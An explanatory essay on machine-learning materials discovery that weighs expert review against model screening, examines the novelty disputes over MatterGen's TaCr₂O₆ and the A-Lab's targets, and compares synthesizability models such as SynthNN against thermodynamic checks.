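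Those figures probably overstate the accuracy. The team drew the conditions from the same results it used to test them. Even a filter that keeps only 70% of good candidates would keep all eight about 6% of the time. For three of the rejected compounds, the diffraction data fit the predicted structure and a disordered one equally well. If those three did form as predicted, s drops to 8/11.

Still, suppose a filter did deliver a base rate of 73%. The illustrative reviewers would then be worth employing only if a lost success cost less than about 1,800 units, which is at most the price of two tests. They might also become less accurate, because software would already have removed the candidates that are easiest to reject. At a base rate of 20%, for example, raising f from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut precision after review from 47% to 26%.

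However, a better model does not always raise the base rate. *Matbench Discovery* includes two versions of one model, and the newer version has a smaller average error but lower precision, 39% against 44%. More of its predictions fall close to the line between stable and unstable, where a small error changes the classification. Better stability predictions may not help much either, because synthesizability is "poorly correlated with stability", according to *Inverse Design of Inorganic Compounds with Generative AI* (2026). In the Discovered Materials test, almost none of the materials found by computation came with a plausible recipe.

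Cheaper tests also weaken the case for review. At a 5% base rate, cutting the cost of a test from 1,000 units to 100 lowers the limit per lost success from 48,000 to about 1,800. Below about 65 units per test, the reviews cost more than the tests they save, and the laboratory should test everything even if a success is worth very little. Mathematics and program search are already in that position. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that checking an answer in these fields costs almost nothing, and that generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has worked well. But biomedical experiments are slow and expensive, and so is most synthesis of new solids.

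If tests stay expensive, testing capacity becomes the main limit. With a base rate of 20%, the 1,000 candidates would include 200 good ones, and the reviewers would accept 300 candidates. A laboratory with 225 places could not test all 300, and would find about 105 successes. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, similarly conclude from an economic model of research that much of the benefit of better prediction may go unrealised without significant investment in testing.

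### When the expert and the model share a blind spot

The 39% precision from two acceptances depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that 95 of the 190 bad candidates the first reviewer accepted have a flaw that neither reviewer can see. The second reviewer accepts all 95, plus a fifth of the other 95. The second review then loses another ten good candidates and raises precision by only about two percentage points, to less than 18%. If 150 had the hidden flaw, precision would fall to 13%, worse than with one reviewer. In simulations, Scannell and Bosley also found that a second test can lower precision if its scores closely follow the first test's but correlate only weakly with the real outcome.

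The model has already screened the candidates, so the bad ones on the shortlist are those it ranked too highly, not typical bad candidates. An expert who would accept 20% of ordinary bad candidates may accept far more of these, especially when judging them by the model's own numbers. In the original example, if the expert accepts half of the bad candidates on the shortlist (f = 0.5), precision after review is only 7%. If f is 0.7, review does not improve precision.

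Disorder is a likely blind spot of this kind. The databases calculate their hulls from ordered crystals, but Di Gianluca and colleagues note that about half the entries in a standard collection of known inorganic structures contain some disorder. A separate model that uses only the formula gave 14 of their 34 targets a better than even chance of being disordered. The team counted none of the 14 as having formed, and classed nine, including the three ambiguous cases, as disordered versions of the prediction. All 14 had looked stable or close to it in at least one database, so a reviewer who relied on energy above the hull would have had little reason to object.

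A second check is more useful if its errors differ from those of the first. Prein and colleagues first tried to make nine candidates chosen by a model that used only composition, and failed with all nine. Most were unrealistic structures of well-known compounds. A model that used only structure avoided those, but gave high scores to unrealistic chemistry such as AsH₄F₇. Candidates on the later list, which produced the team's seven successes, needed high scores from both models, though an expert had also screened the list.

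Drug researchers have met this problem when searching very large libraries of molecules by computer. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes molecules that rank at the top because of errors in the scoring method and can crowd out molecules that work as the library grows. Rescoring with a different type of calculation moved false hits down the list for nine drug targets, with relatively little effect on the molecules that did work.

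Experts help most when they know something the model doesn't. The superconductor researchers who marked down insulating cuprates were correcting an error they knew the model made. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that ranking candidates individually can hide a weakness shared across the portfolio. If all 225 accepted candidates depend on the same mistaken assumption, the laboratory may get no successes, even though each candidate seemed to have a 15.6% chance of success.

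### Why a hazard veto needs a different threshold

For an ordinary candidate, the worst outcome is a wasted test. If a success is worth 30,000 units and a test costs 1,000, it is worth running whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 30, so a reviewer can have serious doubts about a candidate and still be right to accept it.

A hazard adds a much larger possible loss. Suppose a serious accident would cost 10 million units. An accepted candidate with a 15.6% chance of success has an expected profit of about 3,700 units after paying for the test. An accident risk above roughly 1 in 2,700 would turn that into an expected loss. Even a candidate certain to succeed would yield a profit of only 29,000 units, which puts the limit at about 1 in 345. Reviewers should therefore veto a candidate with a 1 in 100 chance of causing such an accident, whatever score the model gives it. Some laboratories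 will refuse to put a price on an injury, and they can directly set the highest risk they will tolerate.

Requiring two reviewers to accept a candidate makes sense when the aim is to avoid wasted tests, but for hazards a single objection should be enough to reject it. If each of two reviewers independently notices 90% of hazards, a veto by either one stops 99% of them, while a rule that both must object stops only 81%. The either-one rule also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of safe candidates, it rejects nearly 10% of them, or about five of the 50 good candidates in the example if all 50 are safe.

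Some teams exclude whole groups of elements. For one of their candidate lists, Di Gianluca and colleagues removed every compound containing any of nine radioactive or toxic elements, including uranium, plutonium and thallium, regardless of the stability listed in the database.

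## Checking whether a predicted material is plausible and new

The number of bad candidates reviewers reject depends on what they look for. Software now does part of the checking of whether a predicted crystal is plausible and new. The two best-known disputes, over MatterGen and the A-Lab, are mostly about novelty. In both, outside chemists explained what had gone wrong only after the teams had made their materials and published the results.

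### Charges, distances and familiar structures

The quickest check is to add up the charges. Oxygen in an oxide nearly always carries −2, and most metals have a few usual values. In TaCrO₄, tantalum at +5 and chromium at +3 balance the −8 from four oxygens. In TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen proposed, the six oxygens carry −12 and tantalum supplies +5 at most, so the two chromium atoms must supply at least +7 between them, probably with one at +3 and one at the less common +4. This is possible, but a chemist might wonder whether the real material would end up closer to TaCrO₄.

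Software can check whether the charges balance in millions of formulas, and Das and colleagues treated this as a hard rule for their halides. As a general test, it is far too strict. Common oxidation states balance the charges in only 37% of the inorganic materials that chemists have already made, and in only 23% of two-element ionic compounds of caesium, where the rule ought to work well. Part of the problem is that fixed charges mean little in alloys, or in any of the three new compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, including GdPt₂Ge. Some families of materials have a more suitable electron-counting rule. The earlier search that yielded 15 of its 16 targets kept to compounds of three elements in equal amounts, with a total of 18 outer electrons per formula unit.

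Distances come next. Chemists can turn the lengths of an atom's bonds into an estimate of its oxidation state:

V = Σ exp((R₀ − Rᵢ) / 0.37)

Here Rᵢ is the length of each bond in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) and R₀ is a reference length for that pair of elements, 1.815 Å for titanium at +4 bonded to oxygen. Six bonds of 1.965 Å give V = 4.0, which matches titanium's +4 state. If a model predicted 2.2 Å for all six bonds, V would drop to 2.1 and the reviewer would have good reason to object.

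Models rarely make such crude errors now. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 95% of MatterGen's structures, the atoms were on average within 0.076 Å of their positions after DFT relaxation. A structure with sensible distances between atoms can still be unstable when the atoms vibrate. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that for eight of their 34 targets, every version below the hull had this fault, and none of the eight formed. The calculation is less help when several structures pass, as with YCoSi, where both the predicted form and the known form that appeared in the furnace passed.

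A chemist also asks whether the arrangement belongs to a known structure type, a pattern that many compounds share, such as rock salt or spinel. An unusual variation on a common type needs a reason. For example, KBaPrWO₆ was predicted to be a variation on perovskite in which potassium and barium alternate in three dimensions. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that atoms on these sites rarely order. When they do, they typically form layers, and the team knew of no perovskite with the predicted pattern.

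A reviewer who knows the neighbouring compounds can also spot a faulty hull. The A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which its database listed as stable, and got LaMnO₃ every time. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, trace this to the calculation for LaMnO₃. Chemists have made LaMnO₃ many times, but DFT puts it 120 meV per atom above the hull. La₅Mn₅O₁₆ appeared stable only because of this error in the energy of its main competitor. A reviewer who knew LaMnO₃ could have caught the problem before the experiment. Comparing databases also takes little effort. Of the 31 targets that Di Gianluca's team found in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

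### Two elements on one site

Disorder is harder to catch. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for example, mix in any proportion, and the two metals occupy the same kind of site at random. A crystallographer might describe one such mixture with a small repeating unit whose metal sites are 75% magnesium and 25% nickel. Standard DFT cannot handle fractional atoms, so databases use a larger unit in which every site holds one element. The atoms can be arranged in that larger unit in many ways, so one disordered material can turn into several ordered "materials", each with its own symmetry and perhaps its own database entry.

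Heat favours the random arrangement. If two elements mix evenly over a set of sites, the randomness lowers the free energy by as much as

kT ln 2 per mixed site

At 1,000 °C, randomly mixing two elements in equal amounts lowers the free energy by about 76 meV per mixed atom. In MgTi₂NiO₆, another A-Lab target, magnesium and nickel make up two of every ten atoms, so mixing them lowers the free energy by about 15 meV per atom overall. The ordered arrangement will be stable in the furnace only if its energy is lower than the disordered one's by more than that. The databases calculate their hulls at absolute zero, where the entropy of mixing does not affect the free energy.

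Diffraction can sometimes show, after synthesis, whether the elements are ordered. Ordering usually adds peaks to the pattern or changes their heights, but X-rays scatter from electrons, so the effect is large only when the elements have very different numbers of electrons. Magnesium has 12 and nickel has 28, and an ordered Mg₃NiO₄ should show an extra peak near 21 degrees. Iron and cobalt differ by only one electron, and for two aluminium-iron-cobalt targets, Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that the extra peaks would have at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest peak.

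Before synthesis, a reviewer can treat similar metals as one element and see whether the structure becomes a familiar, more symmetrical type. Very low symmetry in the predicted structure is a reason to try this. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge that MatterGen produces disproportionately many structures with no symmetry beyond the repetition of the unit cell. The reviewer can also run a disorder model on the formula, as Di Gianluca's team did. The model gives a probability of disorder but doesn't show which elements would mix, and it may be less reliable in unexplored chemistry because it learned from compounds that people had already made.

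### The same compound under another formula

To find out whether a candidate is new, teams usually compare it with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which has about 200,000 entries. The easiest method is to compare formulas, but this can easily miss a known compound whose formula is written differently. For example, one A-Lab target was KNaP₆(PbO₃)₈. Halving the formula and regrouping the atoms gives K₀.₅Na₀.₅Pb₄(PO₄)₃, which belongs to a series of lead phosphates that chemists described in 2011.

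Database labels can be wrong about whether a material is known to exist. The Materials Project marks its entry for YSnCu as "theoretical", although the ICSD contains the compound. It also lists a form of Ta₂CrO₆ as experimentally verified, but according to Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, that form does not exist at that composition. Many known materials, especially disordered ones, are missing from the ICSD.

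Di Gianluca and colleagues relied mainly on such databases when they chose their targets. A later, more thorough literature search turned up papers on YSnCu and two other compounds they had made, along with a 1974 paper that mentioned the composition YCoSi₃ without giving its structure. Even a team that is looking for this problem can easily miss old papers.

### MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆

Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate 8,192 structures for each of four target values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists squeezing from all sides. They filtered the structures for novelty, predicted stability, stability under vibration and the presence of oxygen, which left 75. They picked four of these "after expert inspection" and succeeded in making one, TaCr₂O₆.

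Their novelty check already allowed for disorder. The reference data included 117,652 disordered structures from the ICSD, and the team had written a program to match ordered predictions against them. They also reported that the product was a disordered version of the prediction, with tantalum and chromium sharing sites.

Juelsholt argues that this product belongs to a series of tantalum-chromium oxides that chemists have known since 1971. The series includes TaCrO₄, also written Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂. Another group published its structure in 1972, and that structure is in both the ICSD and MatterGen's reference data. TaCrO₄ has the structure of rutile, a mineral form of titanium dioxide, with the two metals distributed at random.

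The known structure has a repeating unit about 3 Å high with two metal sites, each half tantalum and half chromium. The ordered prediction has a repeating unit three times as high with six metal sites, two for tantalum and four for chromium. If both metals are replaced with a generic M, the taller unit is three copies of the shorter one.

Even for the disordered structure that Zeni and colleagues published after the experiment, the match with the older structure is not obvious. Juelsholt first rotated the older structure by 90 degrees to compare them. The listed oxygen positions still differ after this rotation, with (0.197, 0.197, 0.5) for the new structure and (0.295, 0.705, 0) for the old one, in fractions of the unit's edges. But the crystal's symmetry generates four oxygen atoms from either position, and the two sets agree to within 0.008, which is less than the measurement uncertainty.

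Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's diffraction data and got a different composition, Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, which is closer to TaCrO₄ than to the predicted Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂. The new fit has about 10% leftover chromium oxide by weight, compared with 2% in the original. The results differ because the original fit treats the atoms as if they do not vibrate, an error that a crystallographer should notice at once. Vibration weakens the peaks, so leaving it out makes the calculated peaks too strong. The fit can compensate by replacing tantalum, which has 73 electrons, with chromium, which has 24.

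The new composition is also uncertain. Juelsholt had to assume a correction for an instrument whose details the team had not described, and suggests measuring the sample again. But even fixing the vibration at an unrealistically small value gave 41% tantalum, well above the predicted one-third.

Juelsholt's subtitle, "MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset", is slightly overstated. As Juelsholt acknowledges, nobody had reported the exact ratio of one tantalum to two chromium, so a search for that composition would have found nothing. The better objection is that the rutile form exists at every ratio from pure CrO₂ up to about 65% tantalum. If each unreported ratio counted as a new material, a model could generate an unlimited number of new materials from this series alone. A new ratio might still be worth having if it performed better, but the team's best estimate of this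 one's bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals, lower than the 181 of TaCrO₄.

Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. The criticism is also limited in scope. Apart from some iron oxides, which the MatterGen team had itself described as probably disordered, Juelsholt could not find any other known compounds among the team's released predictions.

### The A-Lab's 58 targets

The A-Lab dispute covers many more compounds. Szymanski and colleagues started with Materials Project entries marked "theoretical" that were on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. They removed compounds with unusual oxidation states, then any composition listed in a reference handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. A check for stability in air cut the remaining 432 candidates to 146, and the team chose its targets from those whose ingredients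 it could easily get.

The robots tried 353 recipes in 17 days. Machine-learning models interpreted the diffraction patterns, and other software fitted them. When the fit was poor and the researchers suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target and counted a match as a success. The paper appeared in November 2023 with "novel materials" in its title and reported 41 successes from 58 targets.

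Leeman and colleagues posted a first version of their critique, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024), within six weeks. They concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as more than half pure, including two that people had finished by hand, and found at least one of four faults in 35 of them:

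- In 24 cases, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the data showed no evidence of order.
- In 18, the calculated pattern was such a poor match that it proved nothing.
- In eight, the structure the A-Lab team fitted to the data was not the one it had set out to make.
- Three compounds were already in the ICSD.

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how strong such an argument can be. The extra peak expected from ordered magnesium and nickel is absent. The spacing of the atoms also gives the composition, because in a simple mixture it varies almost in proportion to the ingredients. The repeating unit is 4.214 Å wide in magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å in nickel oxide and 4.203 Å in the A-Lab's product:

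nickel share = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

The target has a nickel share of 0.25, so the product had the intended composition. However, it was the known random mixture of the two oxides, which a 1992 paper had described at exactly this ratio.

Five other targets contained lead and antimony, and each was an ordered version of a compound reported in one of three papers from 1985 and 1986. Leeman and colleagues point out that these compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

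The critique has weaknesses too. The critics did not have the raw measurements, so they reconstructed them from the published graphs, which lowered the quality of the data. They do not present their own fits as definitive. Some of their conclusions are only that the A-Lab team had not proved its case. For example, the ordered and disordered patterns for MgTi₂NiO₆ are so similar that the predicted material could conceivably have been present.

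### What the correction changed

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in their 2026 *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the paper's title. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the results.

| | Original paper | After correction |
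|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The denominator changed because the team removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake. That left 40 reported successes, of which the team confirmed 36. (It is a coincidence that Leeman's group had also examined 36 products. The two sets are different.)

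The correction answers only part of the critique. The team reports that, for each of the 36, it could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. But a disordered version still counts, so the 63% figure measures how often the robots made something with the right composition and basic structure. It doesn't measure how often they made the predicted ordered crystal, let alone something new.

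The corrected supplement is more informative about novelty because it lists earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 44 of the 57 targets. Szymanski and colleagues found none for the other 13. Counting the inconclusive cases and the two that people finished by hand, the A-Lab obtained 38 of the 44 targets with earlier reports (86%), but only four of the 13 without (31% at best).

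Even the 31% is doubtful, because Leeman and colleagues considered the diffraction evidence inadequate for all four compounds: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. For instance, CaNi(PO₃)₄ should give almost the same diffraction pattern as the known Ni₂(PO₃)₄, so the pattern alone cannot establish that any calcium entered the structure.

### GNoME and how common the problem is

Szymanski and colleagues also checked their targets against predictions from Google DeepMind, whose GNoME project reported up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of the GNoME collection and noticed that it, too, listed ordered versions of known disordered materials as new. Juelsholt cites a 2024 critique by the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri to support the same complaint. Two of GNoME's developers, Merchant and Cubuk, co-wrote the A-Lab paper and signed its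 correction, which deals only with the A-Lab's compounds.

These spot checks can't give a reliable rate for millions of crystals, but they suggest that the problem is common. Leeman's group judged that two-thirds of the 36 A-Lab products they examined had it. The disorder model flagged 14 of the 26 targets that Di Gianluca's team had not chosen for a low predicted chance of disorder. Neither sample is random. The A-Lab worked mostly with oxides and phosphates, while Di Gianluca's team melted metallic compounds, and both cooled their samples from high temperatures, which can preserve disorder.

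GNoME can also list a real compound with the wrong arrangement of atoms, as the ElementsClaw team found with Zr₄VRe₇. A reviewer would have trouble spotting that error by eye.

### What reviewers could have known beforehand

Most of the novelty problems were detectable before the A-Lab heated any samples. Of the 38 earlier reports that match materials the A-Lab obtained, 37 were in print by late 2022, when the Materials Project released the version the team used. A chemist could have found many of them by treating similar metals as interchangeable, rewriting the formula and searching for the whole series. Doing this for 57 targets would take perhaps a few days. The 38th report concerns CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only one of the 36 products in which Leeman's group found none of the four faults. Mineralogists reported it as a new natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

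The same kind of search would have led from TaCr₂O₆ to TaCrO₄. Experts inspected TaCr₂O₆ and 74 other candidates beforehand and still chose it. The main article does not give their reasons. They may have missed the old series, or known about it and decided that a new ratio was interesting enough.

Other faults appeared only in the analysis of the product:

| Fault | Could a review beforehand have caught it? |
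|---|---|
| Target already reported under another formula | Yes, with a search of the literature |
| Target is an ordered version of a known disordered material | Usually, by treating similar metals as one element |
| Competing compound has a wrong calculated energy | Sometimes, if the reviewer knows the compound |
| Poor fit, or a different structure used in the fit | No |
| Atoms with no vibration, and so a wrong composition | No |
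| Calcium may never have entered the crystal | No, although a reviewer could have foreseen the ambiguity |

A reviewer can still approve a candidate that has been reported before, but the team can't count it as a discovery. Known materials are a good test of a robot's ability to follow recipes, and they may be better than new ones because the expected result is already known.

When a candidate is close to a known material, the reviewer can also ask which measurement would distinguish the two. Ordinary X-ray diffraction can distinguish magnesium from nickel in Mg₃NiO₄, but it cannot distinguish iron from cobalt. For those, the laboratory would need another method, such as neutron diffraction, in which the scattering does not depend on the number of electrons. If the laboratory has no access to such a method, it may be better to defer the candidate than to make a powder that cannot be identified.

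## Judging whether a candidate can be made

A candidate can be plausible, new and stable in every calculation and still never form in a furnace. Powders turn into a crystal through diffusion, the growth of tiny seeds and reactions at the surfaces where grains touch. Simulating these processes requires very large models, according to *In the age of big data and AI* (2026), so chemists often rely on what they know about bonding instead. Software can now partly assess whether a candidate can be made, and a few studies have compared its assessments with people's.

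### Why stable compounds fail and unstable ones form

Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it survives because its atoms can't easily rearrange. Such cases are common. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only about half of experimentally reported crystals were stable in calculations. Most of the others were within 67 meV per atom of the hull. A reviewer who rejected everything above the hull would have rejected about half of these crystals, even though they had already been made.

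The opposite mistake is to trust a prediction of stability that holds only because a competing phase was left out. One search listed the vanadium bromide VBr₅ as stable. In *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added two other bromides predicted by the same search to the comparison and found that VBr₅ was 29 meV per atom above the hull.

Even a truly stable compound needs a route by which to form. Making the common ceramic barium titanate, BaTiO₃, from barium oxide and titanium dioxide releases a large amount of energy, 262 meV per atom. But manufacturers usually start with barium carbonate, which reacts only once heat drives off its carbon dioxide. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, calculate that the fresh barium oxide then reacts with BaTiO₃ that has already formed, turning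 it into Ba₂TiO₄. This must react with the remaining titanium dioxide to become BaTiO₃ again. Starting with barium chloride and sodium titanate gives a faster, cleaner reaction, with table salt as the by-product.

Schlesinger and colleagues score a recipe by how well it favours the target over its competitors:

Γ = w₀ΔG + w₁C₁ + w₂C₂

ΔG is the energy change when the target forms, which is negative if the reaction releases energy. C₁ is the extra energy the ingredients would release by forming the best competitor instead, and C₂ measures how readily the finished target reacts with leftover ingredients. The weights w set the importance of each term, and a low Γ is good. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are almost equally far above the hull, at 31 and 33 meV per atom, but the recipes chemists used for them have Γ values of 102 and 40. The LaNb₃O₉ recipe has a strong competitor, LaNbO₄. Chemists still made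 LaNb₃O₉, so a high Γ is a reason for caution but doesn't rule a candidate out.

Of 2,495 published reactions the team analysed, 41% used exactly the ingredients with the lowest Γ. Pires and colleagues found that ranking routes by the largest energy release alone did worse than chance at recovering the ingredients chemists had chosen, because the most energetic reactions involve substances such as reactive metals and peroxides that nobody handles in air. Ranking by the fewest ingredients and then the smallest energy release put the chemists' choice first in 44% of 1,510 recipes.

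Temperature affects whether a candidate can be made. Heating makes LaNb₃O₉ more stable relative to competing phases and LaGaO₃ less stable. Zinc boils at 907 °C, so a zinc compound fired at 1,000 °C may lose some of its zinc. Hot powders can also react with their container, which probably explains why eight samples stuck to their crucibles in the study by Prein and colleagues.

Some compounds need equipment that many laboratories lack. The only reported synthesis of Sm₂CoO₄ used lasers to melt a narrow zone of a rod under argon. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026) tried to make it by heating powders in a furnace and failed every time. Whether a compound can be made therefore depends partly on the laboratory, so a reviewer can correctly reject a candidate that another group could make.

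### Learning from successes alone

To learn which materials can't be made, a model would ideally train on failed syntheses, but chemists rarely publish them. A material missing from a database may be impossible to make, or nobody may have tried.

Positive-unlabelled learning is a way to train a model on such data. The known materials are the positive examples and everything else is unlabelled, not negative. *Bridging the Synthesizability Gap in Perovskites* (2025) describes a common version:

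1. Take all the known materials and an equal number of unlabelled ones, chosen at random.
2. Pretend that the unlabelled ones are failures, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Repeat with new random selections, and combine the classifiers' scores for each unlabelled material.

An unlabelled material that keeps looking like the known ones gets a high score, even though some rounds treated it as a failure.

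Another version corrects for the missing reports directly. Suppose chemists have made and reported a fixed share c of all makeable materials. Then, for any type of material:

P(reported) = c × P(makeable)

If chemists have reported 20% of the formulas of some type, and these are half of the makeable ones, then 40% of the formulas are makeable, including a quarter of the unreported ones. In practice nobody knows what share of the makeable formulas has been reported, and it certainly differs between types of material. Chemists tend to avoid elements that are scarce, expensive or radioactive, so a model can easily misclassify materials containing them as impossible to make.

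The lack of failures also makes these models hard to test. Researchers can measure the share of known materials that a model accepts, but not how many impossible ones it accepts, so a model that accepted every candidate would get a perfect score on that test.

### Twenty experts against SynthNN

SynthNN, published in 2023, uses only a material's chemical formula to predict whether it can be synthesized. Its developers trained it on 53,594 formulas of known crystals and a much larger number of artificial formulas. They applied the correction above because some of the artificial formulas may describe materials that can be made.

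SynthNN's developers then compared it with 20 human experts. Each expert had to pick, from 100 formulas, the nine that belonged to materials somebody had made. The best expert found four, while SynthNN's nine highest-scoring formulas included six. Random guessing would find fewer than one on average. SynthNN's score was typical for it, since it averaged 5.84 out of nine over 267 similar quizzes.

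Combining the experts' answers gave considerably better results than the average expert's. SynthNN's developers suggest this is because chemists specialise in different areas. The experts did worse on formulas containing d-block elements (the transition metals) or f-block elements (the lanthanides and actinides), while SynthNN did about equally well across the periodic table. Experts also chose too many binary compounds (those with two elements), which made up 31% of their picks but only 15% of known inorganic materials.

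It is tempting to conclude that SynthNN should replace the reviewers, but the quiz was quite unlike expert review. The main problem is the 91 decoys. The developers chose the elements in each decoy according to how common they are in real materials, but picked the number of each atom at random from 1 to 20. Only about 4% of three-element formulas produced this way simplify to numbers no greater than four. Most would look strange to a chemist, and few would have balanced charges. SynthNN had trained on a huge number of decoys from the same generator, so it had every chance to learn what they look like. (It is still a little surprising that the experts didn't do better.)

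The quiz also tested whether people could recognise past syntheses. Experts could score a point by remembering a compound, without judging whether it could be made, and they lost a point if they picked a makeable formula that nobody had tried. The developers ran a more relevant test, but only on SynthNN and not on the experts. After training on materials made before 2010, SynthNN accepted 80% of those made in the following decade, at a setting where about a quarter of its acceptances on validation data were correct.

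The experts in the quiz did not review a shortlist that a model had ranked. They saw formulas without structures, energies or literature, and reported spending about half an hour on all 100, or about 18 seconds each. The chemists who voted on OLED molecules had several times as long and could discuss their choices.

### When the decoys look real

Candidates on a shortlist have already passed several checks, so a fairer test uses unmade materials that look reasonable. Prein and colleagues ran such a test with the Materials Project, counting a composition as made if the database listed any experimentally known structure for it. About 28% of the compositions met that condition. The last column below can be calculated from the other two and this 28%.

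| Method | Made compositions accepted | Precision | Unmade compositions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthNN | 82% | 43% | 42% |
| Energy within 50 meV per atom of the hull | 80% | 53% | 27% |
| Prein and colleagues' model | 82% | 76% | 10% |

SynthNN accepted 42% of the unmade compositions here, compared with only three of the 91 decoys (3%) in the quiz, and it had lower precision than a simple stability rule. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, which Prein's team set separately for each method to get the best balance of precision and successes found. But these decoys were also clearly harder. The team's own model had an advantage because it was trained on the same database. Some of the "unmade" compositions are probably makeable, so all three precision figures are likely too low.

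*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with pairs of structures, one made and one known only from calculations. The model picked the made structure 87% of the time. Choosing the structure closer to the hull was right 74% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The labels again came from databases, not from failed experiments.

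Schlesinger and colleagues tested synthesizability models without data on failed syntheses. They generated 2,673 new oxides, each with three elements, and estimated their energies with a fast machine-learned potential. Nearly all successful syntheses in the team's records have an energy above the hull and a Γ below about 100 meV per atom, so a new material that exceeds either limit is unlikely to be makeable. Only 16% of the generated oxides met both limits. The team then applied four published models to the oxides.

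| Model | All 2,673 oxides accepted | Accepted among the 679 that were more than 200 meV above the hull |
|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | 77% | 56% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% | 66% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% | 39% |
| SynthNN | 14% | Close to none |

All four models had accepted roughly 80% to 90% of known materials in their original tests, so those scores did not indicate that three of them would be so lenient. All four agreed on only 14% of the oxides, accepting half of those and rejecting the other half.

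SynthNN came closest to the thermodynamic limits. The random formulas that made the quiz easier may have helped by giving it more examples of truly unrealistic materials. But SynthNN may be too strict, since it accepted only a quarter of the 136 stable oxides.

These limits are only a rough guide. They ignore how fast atoms move, and the Γ calculation covers only recipes with two solid ingredients and no solid by-product. The team didn't try to make any of the oxides, but it concludes that current synthesizability models are probably no more useful than the thermodynamic calculations, which take minutes or hours per material. A reviewer who sees a high synthesizability score for a candidate should ask for the energies as well.

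### From computed lists to the furnace

Prein and colleagues tested their model in the laboratory. One part of the model assesses a candidate's composition and another assesses its structure. Each part ranks all the candidates, and a candidate's final score is the average of its two ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two parts can disagree sharply. The composition part gave a crystal of pure nitrogen a 71% chance of being makeable, while the structure part gave it about 0.01%, because nitrogen molecules don't form the connected network of a typical inorganic solid.

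The model classed 1.3 million of the 4.4 million structures as synthesizable, which is far too many to be useful. About 15,000 of these had an average rank above 0.95 and contained no platinum-group metals. The remaining filters reduced them to about 500, from which the team chose its final 80.

Software then suggested ingredients and a firing temperature for each target. The team chose 24 targets whose recipes were similar enough that it could fire 12 samples at once. This was efficient, but it means the furnace schedule also influenced which candidates the team tested.

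Seven of the 16 samples succeeded, a rate of 44%. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. If the eight other samples, which stuck to their crucibles, count as failures, the rate is 29%, although the team regards those as unfinished. Each target got only one attempt, so a different recipe might work for some of the failures. In one failure, the team wanted Ba₂Gd(CuO₂)₄ and got Ba₂GdCu₃O₇, which belongs to a well-known family of superconductors. A chemist who had worked on cuprates might well have predicted that result.

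Most of the successes had the same structure as a known compound. This is to be expected when a model learns from known compounds and a team picks only its highest-scoring candidates. The team made no low-scoring candidates for comparison, so the 44% success rate doesn't measure how much the model helped.

An and colleagues relied on better calculations instead. They started with 894 materials that an earlier search had reported as stable:

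| Step | Materials left |
|---|---|
| Remove rare-earth compounds, faulty entries, duplicates and materials already in the Materials Project | 603 |
| Recalculate stability with more competing phases | 298 |
| Keep those that survive two simulations of atomic vibration and heat | 166 |
| Recalculate stability with a more accurate form of DFT | 109 |
| Keep the most stable compounds in well-explored chemical systems | 25 |

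More than half of the 603 "stable" materials were no longer stable after the first recalculation. The more accurate DFT also ruled out NiCl₃, which standard DFT had predicted to be stable, by placing it 109 meV per atom above the hull. A chemist could have rejected NiCl₃ without a calculation, because nickel(III) tends to pull electrons from chloride, leaving NiCl₂ and chlorine gas.

The last step favours combinations of elements with many known compounds, where a competing compound is less likely to have been missed. This should reduce false acceptances, but it steers the laboratory away from unexplored chemistry, where the most surprising materials may be. The team didn't try to make any of the 25.

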